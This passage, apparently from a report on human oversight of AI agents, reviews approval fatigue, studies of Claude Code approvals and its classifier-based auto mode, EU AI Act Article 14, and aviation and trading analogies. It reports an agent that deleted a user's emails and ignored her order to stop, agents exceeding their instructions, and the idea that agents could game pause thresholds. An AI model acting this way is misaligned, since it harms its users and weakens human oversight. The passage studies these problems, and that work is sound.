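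Dividing cases between a person and a machine also changes which machine is best. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a person uses what they know about a case to choose whether to decide it themselves or hand it to a machine without reviewing the result. The machine that is best on its own can produce much worse combined results than one designed for the cases people will give it. In the paper's example, travelers might never use a flight-booking AI for business trips, which depend on their employer's rules and their own schedule. The designer should then make it as good as possible at booking personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business ones.

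A security team could divide its work similarly. The automated defender might act alone on machines whose normal traffic it has recorded for months, and leave decisions about a system installed last week to the operator who installed it.

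## Asking a person to approve each action of an AI agent

A security team can divide decisions in advance only if it knows which ones will need a person. Many developers of AI agents don't settle this until the agent is about to act. The agent works alone until it reaches a risky step, such as deleting a file or sending an email, then waits for a person to approve or refuse it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical approval system. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and a refusal blocks the action. The software has to enforce the pause, because an agent may ignore an instruction to check first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started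 deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop.

Requesting approval more often may make an agent less safe, because people who get too many requests may start approving them unread, which is known as *approval fatigue*. This would probably be worse when two agents act against each other, because an automated network defender under attack might need to take dozens of actions in the time it takes a person to read one request.

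### A simulation of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to find when extra approval requests would start to do harm. Turan collected 125 actions that a programming agent might take and labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many were hard cases, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages, which looks alarming but is harmless.

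An AI model, the *guard*, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that scored below a chosen threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after ℓ reviews was

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onward.

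A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sends it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Turan varied the threshold to find where the total was lowest:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
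| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan counted 83 actions as dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, about 35 of them got through at the best setting and about 47 got through when the reviewer saw everything.

The 57% is easy to check roughly. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, a reviewer who saw all 125 would miss

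(0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) + 0.8 × 60) / 125 ≈ 52%

of them. Turan's figure is a little higher, presumably because more of the dangerous actions came late. The same formula implies that five reviewers with 25 actions each would catch everything, so the model gives as much reason to add reviewers as to ask less often.

The main weakness is that Turan assumed the fatigue curve and tested no people, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The labels are also one author's judgement. When an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the pragmatic one rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Their majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions, so in many cases it is debatable whether letting the action through was a mistake. Two-thirds of the actions on the list were dangerous, while nearly every request in ordinary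 work is harmless.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained such a system to classify images. They assumed that an expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls. In one version, it rises from 90% to 100% and then falls toward 70%. Only the images passed to the expert add to the fatigue, so each referral makes later ones less useful. Their system outperformed others that treated the expert's accuracy as constant.

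*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead limits how many cases each expert can receive, using fraud detection as its example. But the experts in both papers were simulated too. This research shows how to ration a person's attention if it declines as assumed, but doesn't establish how it actually declines.

### How carefully people read the requests

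Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 testers to do programming work in a test environment. Once in each session, the experiment replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

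The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failures. Even at the early rate, 83% of the testers would have approved the dangerous command. Most of them performed badly from the beginning, unlike Turan's reviewer, who starts out perfect and then gets much worse. If real users are similar to these testers, asking them less often would help less than the simulation suggests.

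Real users may well be more careful than the testers, who had no projects of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That rate is weak evidence by itself, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one request in a hundred were dangerous. More tellingly, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. They evidently object to some things, although a plan gives them more to disagree about than a single command does.

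People's own accounts suggest that they check some requests more carefully than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely when the action would write or delete something or give the agent extra privileges.

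Asking a person to approve each action is a reasonable way to save effort if the request shows the danger, but requests often don't. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run once approved.

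That paper examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. The paper covers only cases where something went wrong, so these figures can't show how often automatic approval or uninformative requests lead to harm.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check an agent's actions before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command that deletes a database or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code later may not reveal it.

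### From approving to interrupting

Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

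Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who is good at this kind of steering may still miss a dangerous command.

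A survey by Wu and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. The answers were self-reported, but they show no sign that these developers made up for the extra autonomy by being more careful elsewhere.

Agents can also stop themselves to ask questions, so an overseer who holds back doesn't have to notice every problem alone. As tasks became more complex, Claude's requests for clarification increased faster than users' interruptions. But Claude may ask at the wrong moments, and an agent that is confidently mistaken won't ask.

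Companies that build agents for their own business have kept people closer to the work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 68% of deployed agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Only 60 respondents answered that question, in 2025, when agents were much less capable. Checking every ten steps would now be a heavy burden for many tasks. A job of a thousand steps would need a hundred checks, four times as many as the reviewer in Turan's main example can handle.

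### Fewer requests, or better ones

Letting people set rules in advance can backfire. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan asked one group to approve each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

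The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that was asked about every action. The rules themselves let few excessive actions through. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

It is unclear why they approved so many. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan compared whole systems and didn't isolate the cause. Eighteen requests are also too few to show much about how someone would handle hundreds. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that people will automatically read more carefully when they have less to read.

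Giving the approver better information has a clearer benefit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is a permitted recipient and the file name looks harmless, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

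The researchers gave 80 volunteers requests of this kind, half of which were for unsafe actions. With a conventional request, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions. They approved 32.5% when they saw the original instructions and a full log of the agent's actions, and 24.2% when the display also connected the relevant events and stated what the action would do. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% may be due to chance.

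However, the extra reading increased the median decision time from 16 seconds with the conventional request to 33 seconds with the most helpful display. A hundred requests would then take about 55 minutes instead of 27. Better requests are therefore practical only if something else reduces how many are needed.

Earlier review could also help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically appeared about 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. A person who questions the plan at the start may catch an error that someone approving the final command would miss.

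Another way to cut the number of requests is to let a second AI do most of the checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default on most of its plans since August 2026, an AI classifier examines potentially risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. The software goes back to asking a person about each action only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

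The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Having the testers check its decisions would have added very little, because they refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through. But the average tester is a low standard to compare it with. In an earlier trial, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

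A developer can also have an agent request approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million agent actions, 0.8% appeared irreversible, so this rule would produce about one request per 125 actions. The figure depends on an AI model's classification, and a reversible mistake can still be expensive. A person who gets so few requests may also have lost track of what the agent is doing when one arrives, which is another reason to include the history that led to it.

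### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The amount of oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it operates. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action.

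The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The system's design must help them stay aware of automation bias. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

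As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a particular system depends on which dates are in force.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. Awareness, for instance, may not change behavior. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much people used agents. Knowing about such problems is different from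 knowing about one's own bias, but the result gives little reason to expect that warning people about their bias would be enough.

Article 14 also doesn't specify when an overseer should not intervene. It covers the risk of trusting a machine too much but not the risk of trusting it too little, and it gives people the power to override an output without addressing whether they are likely to judge better than the machine. Its closest provision is the requirement for a safe stop, which at least forces the provider to consider what happens when someone presses the button. The Act separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organization could use that training to teach its overseers when to hold back, but it would have to work out for itself when they should.

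## Pauses and overrides in collision avoidance and automated trading

Unlike Article 14, aviation's rules specify when an overseer should leave a machine alone. An air traffic controller must not redirect an aircraft while its pilots are following an automatic collision warning. Futures and stock exchanges instead pause trading automatically when prices move too fast. The machines in both fields followed fixed rules that people had written and couldn't learn, argue or deceive anyone, so they are only an analogy for AI. But they acted on each other faster than people could follow, and investigators have reconstructed what the people did in the meantime, in one case to the second.

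### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Airliners carry a warning system called TCAS, or ACAS in international rules. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German air accident investigators' report on a collision near Überlingen, explains how it works. Each aircraft's system queries nearby aircraft by radio. It uses the replies to work out where they are and how fast they are approaching, and every second it recalculates the time left until the aircraft are closest to each other.

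If two aircraft at high altitude are going to pass too close, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds beforehand. This *traffic advisory* only prepares them. With about 35 seconds left, they hear a *resolution advisory*, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's collision avoidance systems coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". If each aircraft then moves at the required 1,500 feet per minute, the vertical gap between them grows by 50 feet a second, or 1,000 feet in 20 seconds.

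The pilots have to fly the maneuver themselves, and the method depends on both crews following their advisories. If one crew does the opposite, both aircraft move in the same direction.

### Fifty seconds over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. One of the two controllers on duty in Zurich had gone to rest, leaving the other responsible for both aircraft alone.

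| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew hears "climb" and the Boeing's crew hears "descend" |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew hears "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio |
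| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew hears "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard died.

The controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say, so he was just finishing when the resolution advisories sounded. The Tupolev's pilots pushed the nose down in the same second they heard "climb". A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the contradiction. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the controller's second call seemed to confirm this.

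Either of the conflicting plans could have prevented the collision. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed the advisory.

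The BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. Holding back would therefore probably have saved everyone, but he couldn't have known that. International procedures required him to keep aircraft apart as if none carried a collision warning system, so at 21:34:49 he had a duty to act. According to the BFU, if he had given the same instruction a minute earlier, by 21:33:49, the aircraft would have stayed properly separated and neither crew would have heard an advisory.

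### What the controller could not see

The advisories appeared only in the cockpits, with no automatic link to the ground, so the controller could learn of them only by radio. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls at first because the copilot had gone to the lavatory, and then the controller's call to the Tupolev blocked the frequency. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the advisory. By then the controller had moved to another workstation to deal with a third aircraft, and he didn't hear the report.

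The controller's radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds, about three times between the advisories and the collision. He had seen the Tupolev begin to descend and considered the problem solved. In terms of situation awareness, he perceived the descent but did not foresee where it would lead.

Maintenance work that night had cut the direct telephone lines and switched off a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe received their own alert at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. In theory they could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency. They held back, despite having seen the danger in time, because regulations required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area. It is uncertain whether a broadcast would have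 helped, since BFU couldn't establish whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

TCAS could not compensate for the Tupolev's descent either. The system could swap the two advisories during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the direction the new advisories called for. Because both were descending at nearly the same rate, they never met that condition. In another Eurocontrol simulation, a software change that engineers had developed before the accident would have produced the swap, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. *Follow the TCAS RA*, by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, mentions that a later version of the software addressed problems with such reversals.

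### Obeying the advisory over the controller

In August 2002, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sent its member states a letter quoting an existing rule for controllers (ICAO, 2002). The rule said that once a pilot reports a maneuver in response to a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path, but this did not help a controller who never heard the report.

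The guidance for pilots was inconsistent. ICAO's training material gave the advisory priority over the controller's instructions, but its main operating procedures left the decision to the pilot. The Tupolev's manual prohibited maneuvers against an advisory but also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important protections against collisions.

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow the advisory whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2004). Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never maneuver in the opposite direction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the British text of a European rule, also covers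 controllers, who must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". During that time, the controller is not responsible for separating the aircraft from others affected by its maneuver.

One party needs priority because there is no time to settle a disagreement. At Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the advisories and the collision. The pilots also have to make the decision, since only they hear both the advisory and the controller.

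One reason to give the onboard system priority over the controller, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal, is that the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Coordination is probably the stronger reason. At Überlingen, the advisories reached both aircraft, but the controller spoke to only one. A rule that put the controller first would not have prevented the collision, because the Boeing's crew had no instruction from him and would still have followed its advisory to descend.

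The controller's instructions remain binding until the resolution advisory sounds, when the advisory takes priority. *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes pilots who wrongly ignored a controller after hearing only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on their display.

Pilots need not follow an advisory that would endanger their own aircraft, and stall and ground warnings take priority. ICAO also kept a general clause that leaves pilots their "best judgement and full authority". BFU had criticized this kind of wording for allowing a freedom the system can't accommodate, since one crew's choice may defeat the other crew's maneuver.

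That had nearly happened over Japan in January 2001. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) cites the case as a reason for strengthening the rule. The pilot of a Boeing 747 ignored an advisory to climb and continued a descent that the controller had cleared, while the pilot of a DC-10 obeyed an advisory to descend. According to FlightGlobal, the pilots could see each other, and both changed their maneuvers at the last moment. The aircraft came within about 10 meters of each other, and the violent maneuvers injured people on board.

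Pilots may not obey a rule even when it is clear. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a near miss in which a controller told the pilots of a Boeing 767 to "climb immediately", just before their collision avoidance system advised them to descend. They climbed and passed an Airbus with 400 feet of vertical separation. EASA's *SIB 2013-11R1* (2013), a bulletin from Europe's aviation regulator, warned that some crews might still read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they could see the other aircraft.

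Showing the advisories to controllers might prevent some of these contradictions. BFU recommended developing an automatic link to do this, and Europe's air traffic research program tested such a display in simulations. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that the idea was feasible but the tests were inconclusive on whether it improved safety. The display would come too late in a case like Überlingen, where the controller began speaking seven seconds before the first resolution advisory.

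### A five-second pause in the futures market

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the *flash crash*. The SEC, which regulates the stock market, and the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated it together. Their main findings are dated September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page.

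The trouble centered on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the findings. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion, and by 2:45 it had sold about 35,000. By then, investors reducing their holdings, including the fund manager, had sold a net 80,000 contracts, but investors increasing theirs had bought only about 50,000. Other traders had to buy the remaining 30,000.

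At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange, CME, paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

Prices rose after the pause even though the original seller kept selling. Its program ran until 2:51, so it must have sold about 40,000 contracts in the roughly six minutes after the pause, more than in the 13 minutes before it. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, although the exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard. In a passage that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted, the regulators' staff took the similar view that a pause lets people reconsider their strategies and lets algorithms reset. Five seconds is ample time for a trading program, but a person can do little more in that time than notice that trading has stopped.

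But this was a single event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. Prices may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. The timing is consistent with the pause having helped, and no evidence here points to harm, but this doesn't show that the pause ended the crash.

It didn't end the trouble elsewhere, and a second crisis began in individual stocks at about 2:45. When many traders withdraw at once, the only offers left may be *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at. CME Group complained that these quotes allowed valuable shares to sell for a penny.

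### Objections to trading halts

A halt can cause problems if it covers only part of a market. The New York Stock Exchange had its own preset mechanism, which slowed trading in a stock when its price moved quickly, but trading continued on other exchanges that didn't have it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that the regulators' early hypothesis was that this mismatch had made matters worse. CME's pause had the advantage of applying to everyone trading the E-Mini.

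In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule for pausing trading in individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that if a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The rules have changed since.

Choosing how long a halt should last is also hard. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought CME's five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A short pause may be enough to correct a sudden imbalance between buyers and sellers, because it gives buyers time to notice, but traders need longer to work out what a bank's shares are worth if the bank has failed.

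A longer halt, however, gives people more reason to trade before it starts. Suppose a stock has fallen 8% in four minutes and trading stops if the fall reaches 10%. An owner who wants to sell can do so now or risk waiting five minutes without knowing the price at which trading will resume. If many owners sell now, they push the fall to 10% and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The flash crash is poor evidence for or against the effect, because a trader loses little by being caught in a five-second pause.

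The same problem could arise with AI agents, perhaps in a worse form. An agent that could predict which action would trigger a pause might do its most important work first, or stay just below the threshold. Keeping the threshold secret would reduce this risk, but then the agents couldn't plan for a safe stop.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

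Knight used software on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. From July 27, its technicians installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. One technician forgot to copy the code to the eighth server, and nobody checked.

That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once turned that function on. When an order arrived with this setting, the other seven servers handled it correctly, but this one ran the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the function when an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders.

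Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Soon after the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders.

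The technology team looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers also had the old function, so new orders activated it there too. If the orders were spread evenly, the fault could have grown from affecting one order in eight to all of them. The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem", but its order gives neither the time of the removal nor a separate figure for the loss, so we can't tell how much of the $460 million it caused.

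In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

Removing the new code was reasonable, since an update is the natural suspect when a system fails just after it, and going back to the previous version often works. But that works only if the previous version is safe, and here it was the source of the fault. To disconnect the system, staff would not have needed to know which code was responsible, only that the orders were wrong. The positions in the account were strong evidence that the orders were wrong from the beginning.

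Disconnecting the system would have disrupted customers who relied on it, and it handled at least 1% of trading in US-listed shares. Disconnecting also wouldn't have removed the positions Knight already had. But the loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault. If the positions had built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have left Knight with only a ninth of them.

The SEC concluded that Knight should have given its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Knight was the first firm that the SEC (2013) penalized under this rule. It paid $12 million and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including its plans for responding to incidents. In March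 2013, the SEC had proposed Regulation SCI, a broader set of requirements for testing and monitoring critical trading systems. Several of the findings against Knight resembled these requirements, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

Knight's response to an earlier accident shows how narrow such fixes can be. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data to generate real price quotes. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems could send wrong orders.

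### Preset and improvised intervention

These cases are too few and too unusual to establish that preset interventions work and improvised ones don't. Improvisations that end in disaster are also easier to find, because investigators write long reports about them, while a technician who repairs a server in two minutes attracts no attention. Over Japan, two pilots prevented a collision by improvising at the last second, though they had to do so because one crew had decided to ignore its advisory.

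Preset interventions also failed. The New York Stock Exchange's preset slowdown may have made the flash crash worse. Knight's preset limit on order prices didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 that caused the loss. The preset condition for swapping the advisories at Überlingen failed too, though its designers had sensibly wanted to avoid frequent reversals that would make pilots distrust the system.

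With a preset intervention, nobody has to make the decision under pressure. CME's software could pause trading whatever the reason for the fall in prices, and the exchange didn't need to find someone with the authority to stop it. Traders could also learn the rule in advance and account for it in their programs. An improvised intervention can surprise everyone else involved, as the controller's instruction would have surprised the Boeing's crew if they had understood what the Tupolev was about to do.

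The kind of intervention matters at least as much as when it was planned. Knight's staff improvised a repair, which depended on a correct diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute's staff also largely improvised their shutdown in July 2026, but they ended every run instead of trying to correct one, so a wrong diagnosis could have done little damage. A person who has to improvise is therefore probably safer stopping the whole process than changing part of it, if stopping is possible.

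### When stopping is impossible

Aircraft can't be paused in flight, as Bainbridge noted. The two aircraft at Überlingen were approaching each other at about 365 meters per second and were 13 kilometers apart when the resolution advisories sounded. In five seconds, they would have come 1.8 kilometers closer. Pausing the advisories would have made the situation worse, because the aircraft would have kept moving. In a market, by contrast, the exchange can stop all trading in a contract at once, though the delay may harm traders.

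Debates and attacks on isolated test networks can be paused, as a market can. Defending a real network is more like flying, because the operator can't pause the intruder. A company could follow aviation and decide in advance whose action prevails. For example, if the defender blocks an account during an attack, the operator might have to leave the block in place until a predefined check shows that the intruder has gone.

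The case for giving the machine priority is much weaker for an AI defender than for TCAS. TCAS has one narrow task, its advisories usually last less than a minute, and the pilots hear a clear signal when the danger is over. The systems on the two aircraft are also designed to prevent the same collision. An AI defender makes many kinds of decisions against an opponent who wants to mislead it. An intruder who learned that operators couldn't lift a block might provoke the defender into blocking the company's own security staff.
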